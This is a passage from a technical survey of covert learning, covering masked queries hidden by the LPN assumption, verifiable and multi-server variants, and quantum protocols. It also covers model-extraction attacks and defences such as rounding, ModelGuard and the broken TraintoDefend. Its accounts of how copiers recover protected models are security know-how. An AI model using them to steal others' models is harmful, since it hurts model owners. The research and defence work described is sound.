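In the four-feature example, suppose the random inputs are 1100, 0111, 1001 and 1011. With $k = 1010$ and no wrong responses, the labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The learner wants to ask about 0010. It picks $s = 1010$, so it adds the first and third inputs and gets 0101. It picks $e = 0001$, which changes this to 0100, and adding the real query gives $\hat q = 0110$. The response is 1. The learner adds the first and third labels to the response and gets $1 \oplus 1 \oplus 1 = 1$, so it correctly concludes that feature 3 matters.

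If the learner had picked $e = 1000$ instead, $\hat q$ would have been 1111. The response would have been 0 and the decoded bit $0 \oplus 1 \oplus 1 = 0$, which is wrong. Flipping feature 4 did no harm because the target ignores it, but flipping feature 1 changes the response. The learner can't avoid such flips because it doesn't yet know which features the target uses.

### Three sources of error

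In general, wrong responses spoil some of the decoded bits too. Write $\hat y$ for the response to the masked query, $r$ for a bit that is 1 if this response is wrong, and $\rho$ for the string that marks the wrong responses among $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Then

$$\hat y \oplus \langle y,s\rangle = \langle k,q\rangle \oplus \langle k,e\rangle \oplus r \oplus \langle \rho,s\rangle.$$

The first term on the right is what the learner wants to know, and the other three are noise. The term $\langle k,e\rangle$ is 1 if the mask flipped an odd number of features that the target depends on. The bit $r$ is 1 with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it adds little noise when $n$ is large. The term $\langle \rho,s\rangle$ is 1 if an odd number of the responses that the learner added up were wrong.

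Canetti and Karchmer assume that the target is sparse as well, with each feature relevant with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. So $k$ and $e$ each have about $\sqrt{n}$ ones among $n$ positions, and on average they share one position. The number they share is even with probability

$$\frac{1+\left(1-\frac{2}{n}\right)^n}{2} \approx \frac{1+e^{-2}}{2} \approx 0.568,$$

and the same holds for $\rho$ and $s$. The decoded bit is right if both terms are 0 or both are 1, which for large $n$ has a probability of about $0.568^2 + 0.432^2 \approx 0.509$. The published proof uses a looser bound of 0.501. It also states that each inner product equals 1 with probability above 0.56, where it means 0, but this slip doesn't change the result, which depends only on how often the two terms agree.

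Because the bit is right only 50.9% of the time, the learner repeats the whole procedure with new random inputs and new masks, and takes a majority vote. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that a majority of $N$ independent trials is wrong to $e^{-2N\gamma^2}$, where $\gamma$ is the advantage over one half, here 0.0092. Getting this below 1% takes roughly 27,000 repeats for a single bit. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation gives an estimate of about 16,000.

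The total number of queries depends on how many features the learner wants to test. Suppose there are 10,000 features, the target depends on 100 of them, and the learner has a list of 1,000 candidates that includes all 100. If it asks openly, it needs five queries per candidate, or 5,000 in total, to get every bit right with 99% confidence. Each covert round takes 10,000 random queries and 1,000 masked ones, and by Hoeffding's bound the learner now needs about 74,000 rounds, so the total is around 820 million queries. No laboratory could run that many assays. If the queries were predictions bought at Google's 2016 price, they would cost about $410,000.

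Less noise in the mask would make decoding easier for the learner, but it would also make the mask easier for an observer to remove. More noise makes both harder, and with a fixed noise rate the term $\langle k,e\rangle$ soon becomes indistinguishable from a coin toss. A rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps the number of repeats constant as $n$ grows, while the best known attacks still take more than polynomial time.

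### Why the transcript gives nothing away

For parities, the simulator writes down random queries and puts a random bit next to each, without using its random examples. Canetti and Karchmer prove in two steps that an efficient observer can't tell the result from a real transcript. They first replace the learner's masked queries with truly random ones and keep the true responses. An observer who noticed this change could tell LPN labels from random bits, which is the decision version of LPN. They then replace the responses with random bits. The true responses to random queries are also LPN labels, this time with the target $k$ as the secret, so an observer who noticed this change could solve the same problem.

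The second step works only if the observer doesn't know $k$. An observer who knew $k$ could check the responses against it and see that the simulator's were random. The parity result therefore uses a weaker definition, in which the target is drawn at random instead of chosen by the observer. Canetti and Karchmer present this result as a warm-up.

With small changes, the same procedure lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a public line. One plays the learner, the other holds $k$ and answers the queries, and they end up sharing bits that an eavesdropper can't compute. Canetti and Karchmer turned this into a public-key encryption scheme that sends messages of nearly $\sqrt{n}$ bits at once, whereas Alekhnovich's similar scheme encrypts one bit at a time.

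### From parities to decision trees

Few real targets are parities, but every yes-or-no function is a weighted sum of parities. The weight of a parity in this sum, its *Fourier coefficient*, is the share of inputs on which the function agrees with the parity minus the share on which it disagrees. If a function agrees with a parity on 60% of inputs, that parity's coefficient is 0.2. The *degree* of a parity is the number of bits it adds up.

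A learner who finds all the parities with large coefficients has a good summary of the function. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, from 1989, finds them efficiently using membership queries. Nobody knows how to find them efficiently from random examples, even when each parity involves at most about $\log n$ variables. An efficient method would solve the long-standing open problem of learning rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or E".

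Canetti and Karchmer's second algorithm masks the Goldreich–Levin queries. Because the target is now an arbitrary function, adding up responses no longer cancels the mask, and the learner has to extract a weak correlation from many queries. The mask flips each bit with probability 1/8, which multiplies the correlation with a parity of degree $d$ by $(3/4)^d$. About 6% of the correlation is left at degree 10 and less than a trillionth at degree 100, so the method works only for degrees up to about $\log n$.

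The learner can also learn decision trees covertly, because a tree with $s$ leaves is close to a sum of parities of degree at most $\log(4s/\varepsilon)$. It finds these parities covertly, estimates their coefficients from random examples and predicts with the sign of the weighted sum, so its output is a formula rather than a tree.

| What the learner finds | Possible targets | Noise in the mask | Time LPN must take | Guarantee |
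|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parity | Random sparse parities, with noise | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | More than any polynomial | Within $\varepsilon$ of the best parity in the class |
| All large coefficients of low degree | Any efficiently computable function | $1/8$ | More than $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ for every constant $c$ | The complete list |
| A substitute for the best small decision tree | Any efficiently computable function | $1/8$ | More than $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ for every constant $c$ | Error at most 4 times the best tree's, plus $\varepsilon$ |

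The last two results need a stronger assumption about how long LPN takes to solve, although for a noisier version of the problem. Because of the factor of 4, the guarantee allows an error of 16% if the best small tree is wrong on 4% of molecules, and it is no better than tossing a coin if the best tree is wrong on 12.5%. All three results assume that every combination of features is equally likely, which is not true of real molecules.

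The decoding step for these two results seems to have a gap in the September 2021 version. To compensate for the mask, the learner multiplies each response by the parity of the fresh random bits that the mask's secret selects. The proof that the learner succeeds requires this parity to be slightly more likely to be even than odd. But the secret always selects at least one bit, so the parity is equally likely to be even or odd, and multiplying by it erases the information in the response. The proof of privacy doesn't use this step, but until someone repairs it, the results on Fourier coefficients and decision trees are less well supported than the one on parities.

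### An intermediary that changes the responses

In *covert verifiable learning*, the intermediary may alter any response, as a laboratory that fakes results would, and the learner may abort. The learner must have only a small chance of accepting a bad result, however the intermediary cheats. The learner also receives some random examples that it knows to be correct, which give it something to check against.

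The learner works in rounds and tosses a coin before each one to decide whether to learn or test. In a learning round it sends masked queries. In a test round it sends inputs from its own examples, whose labels it already knows, and aborts if any response is wrong. The test inputs are random and the masked queries look random, so an efficient intermediary can't tell the two kinds of round apart.

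To deceive the learner, the intermediary has to lie in every learning round and tell the truth in every test round. A single truthful learning round is enough for the learner to succeed. If the intermediary can't tell the two kinds of round apart, it has to guess each time, and its chance of guessing correctly in all of ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. An intermediary that could do noticeably better would be able to distinguish masked queries from random ones, and could therefore solve LPN.

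Canetti and Karchmer consider three versions, which differ in who knows the correct examples. In the version above, the intermediary may discover them after the learning ends. In the hardest version, they are public from the start, so the intermediary would recognize a test that used these inputs. The learner therefore also masks the test inputs, and uses its secrets to check whether the responses correlate with the known labels as expected. This result covers short rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", and it was the first protocol for verifying a learned model without any private examples.

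If the examples stay private permanently, some targets can be learned covertly without any assumption about LPN. Suppose the bank's rule depends on only a few of 1,000 attributes. The learner takes an applicant from its private examples, changes one attribute at random and asks for the decision. If the decision differs from the original applicant's, the changed attribute matters. The observer sees only the altered applicant, who is as random as the original. For a rule that depends on three attributes, about 23,000 such queries find all three with 99% confidence.

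Canetti and Karchmer call this method's privacy perfect, in the sense that even an observer with unlimited computing power learns no more than from random examples. But the observer still gets 23,000 random applicants and their decisions, and a computer can easily try all 166 million sets of three attributes on them. With ten relevant attributes, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets, which is too many to try.

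### Dividing the queries between servers

The masks have to be elaborate because one observer sees every question and answer. In *Locally Covert Learning*, Holmgren and Jawale (2023) instead let the learner divide its queries among $k$ servers and limit only what any $k-1$ of them could learn by pooling their records. For any fixed $k$, they give an efficient algorithm that learns every *Fourier-sparse* function, which is one with few nonzero Fourier coefficients.

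The benefit is clear with two servers and a parity target. To ask about a query $q$, the learner picks a random input $x$, sends $x$ to one server and $x \oplus q$ to the other, and adds the two responses. The $x$ cancels, leaving the response to $q$. Each server's record contains only random examples. In the example with 10,000 features and 1,000 candidates, seven such pairs per candidate are enough, so the learner makes 14,000 queries instead of 820 million. The queries themselves no longer need masks, but each server still has thousands of noisy examples, so the target stays hidden only if LPN is hard.

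This would suit a drug company that can hire two laboratories and trust them not to share information with each other. It is no use to someone copying a paid model, because the model's owner sees every query wherever it arrives.

Anand and colleagues remove the hardness assumption by giving the learner a second source of information that the observer can't see. Their simplest example is learning a noiseless parity of $n$ bits. The learner publicly requests random examples until it has $n-10$ independent equations, which leave 1,024 possible targets. It then identifies the target privately with about 1,024 *statistical queries*, which return an approximate average over all inputs instead of the label of one. The observer can only guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. They extend the idea to quantum experiments, in some cases only against eavesdroppers with restricted physical abilities.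 They also remark that there has been little progress on new algorithms for the original model since 2021, and suggest that its dependence on hardness assumptions and its demanding definition may be the reasons.

### How safe the assumption looks in 2026

Nobody has proved that LPN is hard. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call it a foundational assumption in cryptography and describe a weakness in its support. For a related problem, *learning with errors* (LWE), cryptographers have shown that random instances are hard if certain other problems are hard in the worst case. Existing proofs of this kind for LPN cover only a limited range of noise rates. The main evidence that LPN is hard is that people have tried to solve it and failed. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) lists several learning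 problems to which LPN reduces, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would also break LPN.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other claims of hardness. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each, and held that it takes $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs only about

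$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps for $n$ variables.

Covert learning doesn't rely on this hypothesis, and the new algorithm is not an attack on LPN. The direct translation of LPN into 3-SAT uses about $n^2$ variables, because each of $n$ examples involves a sum of about half of the $n$ secret bits. For a formula of that size, the new algorithm's running-time bound is worse than the time it takes to try all $2^n$ secrets.

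Even an equally large saving for LPN itself would not refute the assumptions. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the exponent in the new running time is still $n^{1-o(1)}$, only slightly below $n$. The result on decision trees assumes that LPN takes more than $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ steps, and the result on parities assumes only that it takes more than a polynomial number. The saving is also only theoretical for now. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) worked out the constants for formulas whose number of conditions is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. For these formulas, the proven running time beats brute force only when the formula's size is a number with more than 300 million digits.

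LWE resembles LPN but uses arithmetic modulo a larger number and adds a small error to every label. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples*, proved that for some choices of modulus and error an algorithm can tell LWE labels from random ones in $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ steps. That too is far more than $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, which ChatGPT wrote at his prompting, applies the technique behind the new 3-SAT algorithms to LWE. According to the text, the attack is not practical because it would help only at astronomical sizes.

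In late November, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the new encryption standards. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that the standards remain secure against it. Experts quoted in Brumfiel's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the attack may never be usable. It concerns lattices, not LPN.

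No attack published in 2026 appears to break either of the LPN assumptions that covert learning uses. But a laboratory can keep its transcripts, so a drug company that relies on masked queries needs LPN to stay hard for as long as its findings are worth hiding.

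## Hiding the hypothesis class as well as the target

A drug company may want to hide which features it is testing, as well as what it learns from the tests. Suppose its molecules have 10,000 features and its chemists believe only 1,000 of them could affect activity. If the company openly orders one compound to test each of these 1,000 features, the laboratory can work out the list from the orders. A rival who gets the list can skip nine tenths of the search, even if the final model stays secret.

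The list defines a hypothesis class by restricting the company to models built on those 1,000 features. If the target is a parity, the class contains it when the list includes every feature the target depends on. If even one is missing, every parity in the class agrees with the target on only half of all molecules, no better than chance.

The choice of class can also reveal other people's findings. Canetti and Karchmer mention *tolerance testing*, which checks whether a class contains any good approximation to the target. If a company chose its class after such a test, revealing the class would also reveal the test's result.

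### A simulator that isn't told the class

In covert learning, the simulator that fakes a transcript receives random examples and the number of queries, but not the hypothesis class. It therefore produces the same kind of fake whether the company is considering a class $H_1$ or a class $H_2$. If both real transcripts look like the fake to an efficient observer, they must also look like each other:

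$$\text{transcript}(H_1) \overset{c}{\approx} \text{simulated transcript} \overset{c}{\approx} \text{transcript}(H_2).$$

*Hypothesis-hiding* conceals the learner's hypothesis class as well as its target from an observer. It applies only to classes that need the same number of queries and belong to an agreed collection, which the observer knows. For the parity algorithm, the collection has one class for every subset of the 10,000 features. The laboratory may know that the company is fitting a parity, but not which features the company is considering.

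If the collection contains only one class, the guarantee is empty, because whoever designs the simulator can build that class into it. This is the usual realizable case, in which the target belongs to a fixed, publicly known class. For such cases, Canetti and Karchmer define a weaker notion that hides only the target and gives the simulator the class.

The company could save queries by masking them only within the 1,000 candidate features and leaving the other 9,000 out of every compound. Each round would then take 2,000 queries instead of 11,000. A simulator that knew the list of candidates could fake this transcript, so the target would stay hidden as long as LPN is hard for 1,000 features. But the laboratory would learn the list by seeing which features never appear.

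A learner may have a reason to hide its choice of hypothesis class even when it knows a class that contains the target. Some compounds are unstable or expensive to make, so the company might settle for a simpler class that avoids them. It would then be in the agnostic case by choice, and the class it picked would again reflect private judgement.

### What the number of queries gives away

Covert learning doesn't protect whatever the number of queries reveals, because the simulator receives that number. Each round of the parity algorithm includes one masked query per candidate feature, and the number of rounds also grows slowly with the number of candidates. An observer who knows the algorithm and its accuracy settings can therefore calculate the number of candidates from the total number of queries.

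The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 features, a target that depends on 100 of them, and 99% confidence.

| Candidate features | Rounds | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60,000 | 600 million |
| 1,000 | 74,000 | 820 million |
| 2,000 | 79,000 | 950 million |
| 10,000 | 89,000 | 1.8 billion |

The total can't reveal the list itself, because a number below a billion carries at most 30 bits of information and specifying 1,000 features out of 10,000 takes about 4,700. But the list's size alone may interest a rival, since a company with 100 candidates has presumably made more progress than one with 2,000.

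A company can hide the number of candidates on its list by adding random queries, which the laboratory can't distinguish from masked ones if LPN is hard. With 1,000 candidates, it can match the total of a company with 2,000 by adding 130 million queries, an increase of 16%. To hide the size completely, it has to pad to the total for the full 10,000 candidates, which more than doubles the number of queries. It also has to choose this ceiling without reference to its list, or the ceiling will reveal something about the list.

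Canetti and Karchmer's algorithm for decision trees already includes this kind of padding. Its collection consists of all subsets of the small decision trees, and it searches over all $n$ features whichever subset the learner has in mind. The same search works for every subset because no subset contains a better tree than the best small tree overall. The number of queries depends on the largest tree size allowed, but that size is public because it is part of the collection's definition.

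### Random queries hide the class for free

A learner that uses only random examples makes no choices that an observer could interpret. In the bank example, the learner collects data on 532 random applicants, then looks for a rule in private. It could even pick its hypothesis class after collecting the data. Anand and colleagues point out that when learning from random samples, data collection is identical for any two classes that need the same number of examples.

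The sample size can still leak information about the size of the class. The 532 applicants were enough for a class of $3^{20}$ rules over 20 attributes. If the learner were sure that only six particular attributes mattered, its class would have $3^6 = 729$ rules, and 224 applicants would be enough. An observer who sees a request for 224 applicants can guess that the class is small, but not which six attributes it uses.

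The applicants and their decisions still give away the bank's rule, so a learner can hide the class completely while exposing the target completely.

### Hiding the analysis from the owner of the data

Canetti and Karchmer's definition requires the learner to hide the target and the class together. Anand and colleagues separate the two. *Target-covertness* means the observer learns nothing useful about the unknown function, and *strategy-covertness* means it learns nothing about how the learner approaches its task. The strategy includes the hypothesis class and other things, such as which statistics the learner is trying to compute.

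Strategy-covertness alone makes sense when the observer owns the data. Suppose a cloud service holds records of loan applicants and answers only statistical queries, which return approximate averages over all records. An analyst wants the average of $2x_1x_3 - x_2$, where each $x_i$ is 1 if an applicant has attribute $i$ and 0 otherwise. The service can already compute any average over its records, so the analyst only wants to hide which one they are interested in.

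The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the analyst can ask for the averages of the *monomials* $x_1x_3$ and $x_2$ separately. If the service returns 0.30 and 0.50, the analyst privately computes $2 \times 0.30 - 0.50 = 0.10$. The service never sees the coefficients 2 and $-1$, but it learns which monomials the analyst asks about.

Asking for every possible monomial would hide that too. With 1,000 attributes and products of at most three of them, however, there are about 167 million monomials. Anand and colleagues propose asking for random mixtures of all the monomials instead. Write $c$ for the analyst's list of coefficients, mostly zeros, and $m$ for the list of monomial averages. The analyst wants $c \cdot m$. It draws a matrix $R$ of random numbers with one row per query, and each row gives the coefficients of one mixture. The service returns approximately $Rm$, the analyst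 privately computes $Rc$, and with high probability

$$(Rc)\cdot(Rm) \approx c\cdot m.$$

This works because a suitable random projection to fewer dimensions roughly preserves dot products (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). The privacy is perfect, even if the service sees all of $R$ and has unlimited computing power, because the analyst draws $R$ without looking at $c$.

The number of mixtures needed is proportional to

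$$\frac{B_c^2B_m^2}{\tau^2}\ln\frac{1}{\eta},$$

where $\tau$ is the error the analyst allows, $\eta$ is the chance of failure, and $B_c$ and $B_m$ are upper bounds on the lengths of the vectors $c$ and $m$. The bound that Anand and colleagues suggest for $B_m$ is the square root of the number of monomials. With coefficients of ordinary size, this makes the number of mixtures larger than the number of monomials, so the analyst would do better to ask for all of them.

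The method saves queries when the averages are known to be small. Suppose each attribute and the bank's decision are coded as $+1$ or $-1$, every combination of attributes is equally likely, and the analyst wants the decision's correlations with products of attributes. Those correlations are Fourier coefficients, whose squares add up to 1, so $B_m = 1$ and the number of mixtures no longer depends on the number of monomials. But each answer has to be very precise. If 2,000 mixtures are enough for an allowed error of 0.1 and $B_c = 1$, the service has to answer each one to within about 0.0006.

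None of this hides the data from an outsider who sees both the mixtures and the answers, because the outsider can choose any coefficients $c'$, compute $Rc'$ and decode an average, just as the analyst did.

### Hiding the target when there is no strategy to hide

In their parity example, Anand and colleagues do the reverse. They imagine a genomics group with an old data set whose individual labels are unreliable but whose averages are good enough to answer statistical queries in private. The group asks a field team for fresh, noiseless random examples, which the team can read. The group doesn't choose these examples, so the team can't learn a strategy from them. The group only wants to keep the team from working out the function.

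The group stops at $n-k$ independent examples of an $n$-bit parity, which leaves the field team to guess among $2^k$ candidates. Suppose the four-feature target is 1010 and the public examples are 1100 and 0111, both with label 1. Four candidates remain: 1010, 1001, 0100 and 0111.

The group finds the target with a private knockout tournament among the candidate parities. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. In a match between $t_1$ and $t_2$, the group asks for the share of all inputs on which the two disagree and the true label matches $t_1$. If $t_1$ is the target, the share is one half, and if $t_2$ is the target, it is zero. An answer within $1/6$ of the true share is enough to tell these cases apart, so the target wins every match it plays. If neither candidate is the target, it doesn't matter which one advances. A tournament with $2^k$ candidates takes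 $2^k-1$ matches.

With statistical queries alone, the number of queries would grow exponentially with $n$. With the public examples, the number of private queries depends only on $k$, but it doubles each time the observer's chance of success is halved. Limiting the field team to a one-in-a-million chance takes about a million private queries.

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the field team learns 990 of the 1,000 equations needed to determine the target. Even so, it can work out labels only for sums of public inputs, which make up one input in 1,024. A wrong guess at the target gives the correct label on only half of all inputs. But ten more independent examples from any source would reveal the target. Masked queries don't have this weakness if LPN is hard, because noisy random examples then don't help an efficient observer.

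### Quantum data

Anand and colleagues' main results concern learners who use someone else's quantum equipment. A quantum experiment prepares a state of several *qubits*, the quantum version of bits, and measuring the state gives a random outcome. To estimate an average, the learner needs many copies of the state and must normally choose measurements suited to the quantity of interest. Those choices would reveal the learner's strategy to the equipment's operator.

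A technique called *classical shadows* avoids this. For each copy, the physicist asks the operator to measure every qubit in one of three directions, picked at random. The physicist can later combine the outcomes to estimate any quantity that involves only a few qubits. The number of copies needed grows like $4^k\log m$, where $k$ is the number of qubits per quantity and $m$ is the number of quantities. The directions the operator sees don't depend on which quantities the physicist will compute. As in the classical case, the number of measurements may reveal something about $k$, $m$ and the accuracy.

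The counterpart of the parity example uses quadratic functions, in which some bits matter alone and some matter in pairs. Public measurements on two copies of a state at a time identify all the pairs, but their outcomes do not depend on which bits matter alone. The learner finds those bits with $n$ private averages. An observer can name the whole function with probability at most $2^{-n}$, so here privacy improves exponentially while the number of private queries grows only in proportion to $n$. For 100 bits, the observer learns 4,950 of the 5,050 numbers that define the function, but any wrong guess at the other 100 gives a function that agrees with the target on only half of all inputs.

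In a third group of results, the queries are quantum states. The learner sends a state to a public device, which applies the unknown function to the state and returns the result. The learner can also make ordinary membership queries in private. Anand and colleagues prove that for some families of functions no protocol can hide the returned data from an unrestricted eavesdropper, so they restrict what the eavesdropper can do.

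If the eavesdropper sees only the returned states, the learner can scramble each state with a random pattern of signs before sending it and undo the pattern afterwards. Without the pattern, the returned state looks completely random. An eavesdropper who also sees the outgoing states could read the pattern, so the learner instead sends one half of an entangled pair and keeps the other. An eavesdropper with no quantum memory has to measure the half that was sent to learn anything. This damages the entanglement, which the learner can detect by testing some of the returned states. The proof assumes that the eavesdropper treats every query the same way and measures often enough to be caught.

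With these protocols, a learner can privately solve Forrelation and Simon's problem, both of which take exponentially fewer quantum queries than classical ones. Forrelation is the problem of deciding whether one function is strongly correlated with the Fourier transform of another, and Simon's problem is to find a hidden pattern of repetition in a function. The protocols use polynomially more queries than the unprotected algorithms. When the quantum advantage is small, the extra queries cancel it, and the learner might as well make all its queries in private.

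None of these results needs a hardness assumption. Canetti and Karchmer rely on LPN because their transcript contains enough information to determine the target, and only the amount of computation required prevents an observer from finding it. In the protocols of Anand and colleagues, the observer either never receives that information or can't extract it without leaving traces. However, hiding the target this way requires a private source of data, which a drug company doesn't have if it gets every measurement from the same laboratory.

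### Unreadable measurements and private retrieval

Covert learning grew partly out of work on measuring physical objects. In *Cryptographic Sensing*, Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues (2019) asked whether someone can measure an object so that an outside observer can't interpret the readings. This reverses the roles in learning, since the unknown is an object instead of a function and the learner chooses which functions to apply to it. They also framed the question in terms of learning, asking whether a contrived set of labelled examples can be useless to anyone who doesn't know how it was designed.

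According to Canetti and Karchmer, cryptographic sensing protects only the object. It doesn't try to hide what the measurer expected to find or deal with an intermediary who changes the readings. It mostly aims to recover the object exactly from noiseless measurements, and it can hide any object that is unpredictable enough. Its methods cover linear functions over the integers or with larger moduli, but not parities. The lack of noise is also a limitation, because if a large set of noiseless labelled examples of a linear function is public, anyone can solve for the function, whatever measurements are chosen. With noisy labels, a parity can stay hidden even when many examples are public, provided that LPN is hard.

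Private information retrieval hides which record a client fetches from a database. The simplest method is to download the whole database, much as the analyst could ask for every monomial. If there is only one server and its computing power is unlimited, no method that uses less communication gives complete privacy. Privacy is easier to achieve with two servers that hold the same records and don't communicate with each other. Suppose the records are the bits 1, 0, 1, 0 and the client wants the third. It asks one server for the sum of a random set of records, say the first and second, and gets $1 \oplus 0 = 1$. It asks the other server for the sum of the same set with the third record added, and gets $1 \oplus 0 \oplus 1 = 0$. The two answers differ, so the third record is 1. Each server receives only a random set, which doesn't reveal the record the client wants.

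The same trick lets a learner split a parity query between two servers, and protocols of this kind inspired the model that Holmgren and Jawale use. The four records are the bits of the target 1010, and fetching the third record means asking whether feature 3 matters. But the database's operator already knows all the records, so the client has no target to hide. As Anand and colleagues note, private information retrieval hides which record the client fetched, but not the records themselves or anything else about the client's strategy.

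A drug company couldn't simply use such a protocol with its laboratories. To hide which record the client wants, the servers have to include many records that it doesn't want. This takes little work if the records are already on disk, but a laboratory has to run an assay to produce each one. For a parity target, a single compound can replace a sum of records, but for most other targets the laboratory would have to synthesize and test thousands of compounds to answer one question.

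## Protecting a model's predictions, and how that differs from protecting the learner

A drug company that masks its queries is protecting what it hopes to find out, whereas a bank that sells predictions worries that its clients may be using them to copy its model. "Protecting predictions" can mean three things, each protecting a different party's secrets. A model's owner can alter its responses so that copies work poorly, which protects the model. An encrypted service can hide inputs and outputs from the server, which protects the client. Differential privacy limits what a model or its predictions reveal about any single training record, which protects the people in the training data.

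### Rounding the probabilities

In the two-feature example, the copier received the probabilities 0.5, 0.731 and 0.269 and solved for weights of 1 and $-1$. Suppose the service rounds to one decimal place, so the copier sees 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The logit of 0.7 is 0.847, so the copier now gets weights of about 0.85 and $-0.85$. For the input $(3,1)$, the copy returns 0.845 instead of 0.881. But it still accepts exactly when the first feature is larger than the second, so every decision stays the same. With less symmetrical weights, rounding would also tilt the boundary a little.

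With enough queries, a copier can also recover the original weights. Along the inputs $(t,0)$, the response switches from 0.6 to 0.7 where the unrounded probability is 0.65, and from 0.7 to 0.8 where it is 0.75. The copier can find these switches at $t=0.619$ and $t=1.099$ by repeated halving. The logits of 0.65 and 0.75 are also 0.619 and 1.099, so the first weight is 1 and the bias is 0. Rounding made the copier send more queries, but it didn't limit the precision of the copy.

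Much the same happened with neural networks. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding disrupted attacks that locate kinks in a ReLU network's output, because it erased the tiny differences they measure. Noman and colleagues then adapted the attack to measure slopes over longer stretches, and it recovered the models despite the rounding.

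Wu and colleagues broke TraintoDefend, a 2025 defence that leaves the outputs alone and trains the network's units to have similar weights. Its designers hoped that such units would switch on and off together and blur the kinks. But units with similar weights can still switch at separate points. The old attack had failed at a later step, when it mixed up the units while sorting its measurements. With a better sorting rule, Wu and colleagues recovered the protected layer's weights, up to scale, in all six networks they tested, whereas the old rule had recovered none of them.

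### Distorting the probabilities on purpose

An owner can distort its model's predictions more carefully than by rounding them. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) imposes two limits for the sake of honest users. The most likely label must stay the same, and the absolute changes to the probabilities may add up to at most $\varepsilon$. In the main experiments $\varepsilon$ is 1, out of a possible 2, so a service that is 95% sure may report 55%.

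ModelGuard-W, one of two versions of ModelGuard, uses linear programming to find the permitted response that would most mislead a copier who trains on the response as given. A copier who knows the method can instead work out which true predictions would have led to that response, and train on their average.

ModelGuard-S makes this reconstruction harder by returning the same response for many different predictions. For each label, the service keeps a list of responses it has already given. For each new prediction, it returns the first entry on the list within $\varepsilon$ of it. If there is none, it returns the true prediction and adds it to the end of the list.

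Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the list for "accept" is empty. The first prediction is 0.731, so the service returns 0.731 and records it. The second is 0.90. Its accept and reject probabilities each differ from the recorded ones by 0.169, a total of 0.338, which exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the service adds 0.90 to the list. The third is 0.82. It is closer to 0.90, but 0.731 is also within $\varepsilon$ and comes first in the list, so the service returns 0.731, as it would have before 0.90 was added. If the service always picked the nearest entry, its response to a repeated query could change as the list grew, and the copier could infer from the change that the true prediction lies near the border between two entries.

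Tang, Dai and colleagues tested both versions on image classifiers, against copiers who sent either 50,000 ordinary photographs or synthetic inputs they had generated. The copiers knew the target's architecture and the defence. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy under each defence.

| Images | Original | No defence | One decimal | Label only | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
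| 256 kinds of object | 85.7% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 75.8% | 80.8% | 75.2% |
| 200 bird species | 82.2% | 71.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% | 67.7% | 55.6% |
| 100 kinds, small pictures | 75.1% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 61.2% | 62.5% | 59.7% |
| 10 kinds, small pictures | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 85.4% |

Rounding the predictions gave little protection. ModelGuard-W worked very well against a naive copier, whose copy of the 256-object model reached only 56%, but a copier who undid the distortion reached 80.8%. That second attack had a somewhat unrealistic advantage, because its table of possible predictions came from near the true ones, which a real copier wouldn't know.

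ModelGuard-S seems to protect a model about as well as returning only the label. It can't do better, since it never changes the top label and a copier can always ignore the probabilities. Where the table shows a lower figure for ModelGuard-S than for labels alone, the copiers hadn't tried their best label-only method against it. With only ten classes, labels are nearly all a copier needs, and no defence in the table lowered the best copy's score by more than 2.5 percentage points.

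Unlike returning only labels, ModelGuard lets honest users keep the model's confidence, which some of them use to spot images unlike anything the model trained on. On a standard score for this task, random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. ModelGuard-S kept the score at 0.8 or higher for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.75, and in most cases above 0.7 for $\varepsilon$ up to 1.5, whereas with labels alone it is always 0.5. ModelGuard-S also added almost no delay to a response, while the linear programming in ModelGuard-W slowed responses considerably.

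### Why random errors hardly help

A service could also give wrong answers at random. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, a 2025 paper about models that classify the parts of a network, tested a service that flipped 10% of its labels. Honest users lost accuracy, and the paper's copying method still outperformed the other attacks. *HE-OFT* (2026) describes a scheme for training and serving models under encryption. According to that paper, if each response is wrong with probability $\rho$, below one half, copying takes at most $8/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many queries, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For 10% errors, the factor before the logarithm is 12.5.

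Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) developed a general theory of such defences, which they call *model privacy*. It rates a defence $M$ by two quantities. The *utility loss* is the average error that the defence adds to an honest user's responses:

$$u_n(M)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f^*(X_i),\tilde Y_i\big)\right].$$

Here $f^*(X_i)$ is the true response to the query $X_i$, $\tilde Y_i$ is the altered one, and $\ell$ measures the difference. The *privacy level* is the error of the copy when the copier uses its best strategy and the target is the hardest one for that strategy:

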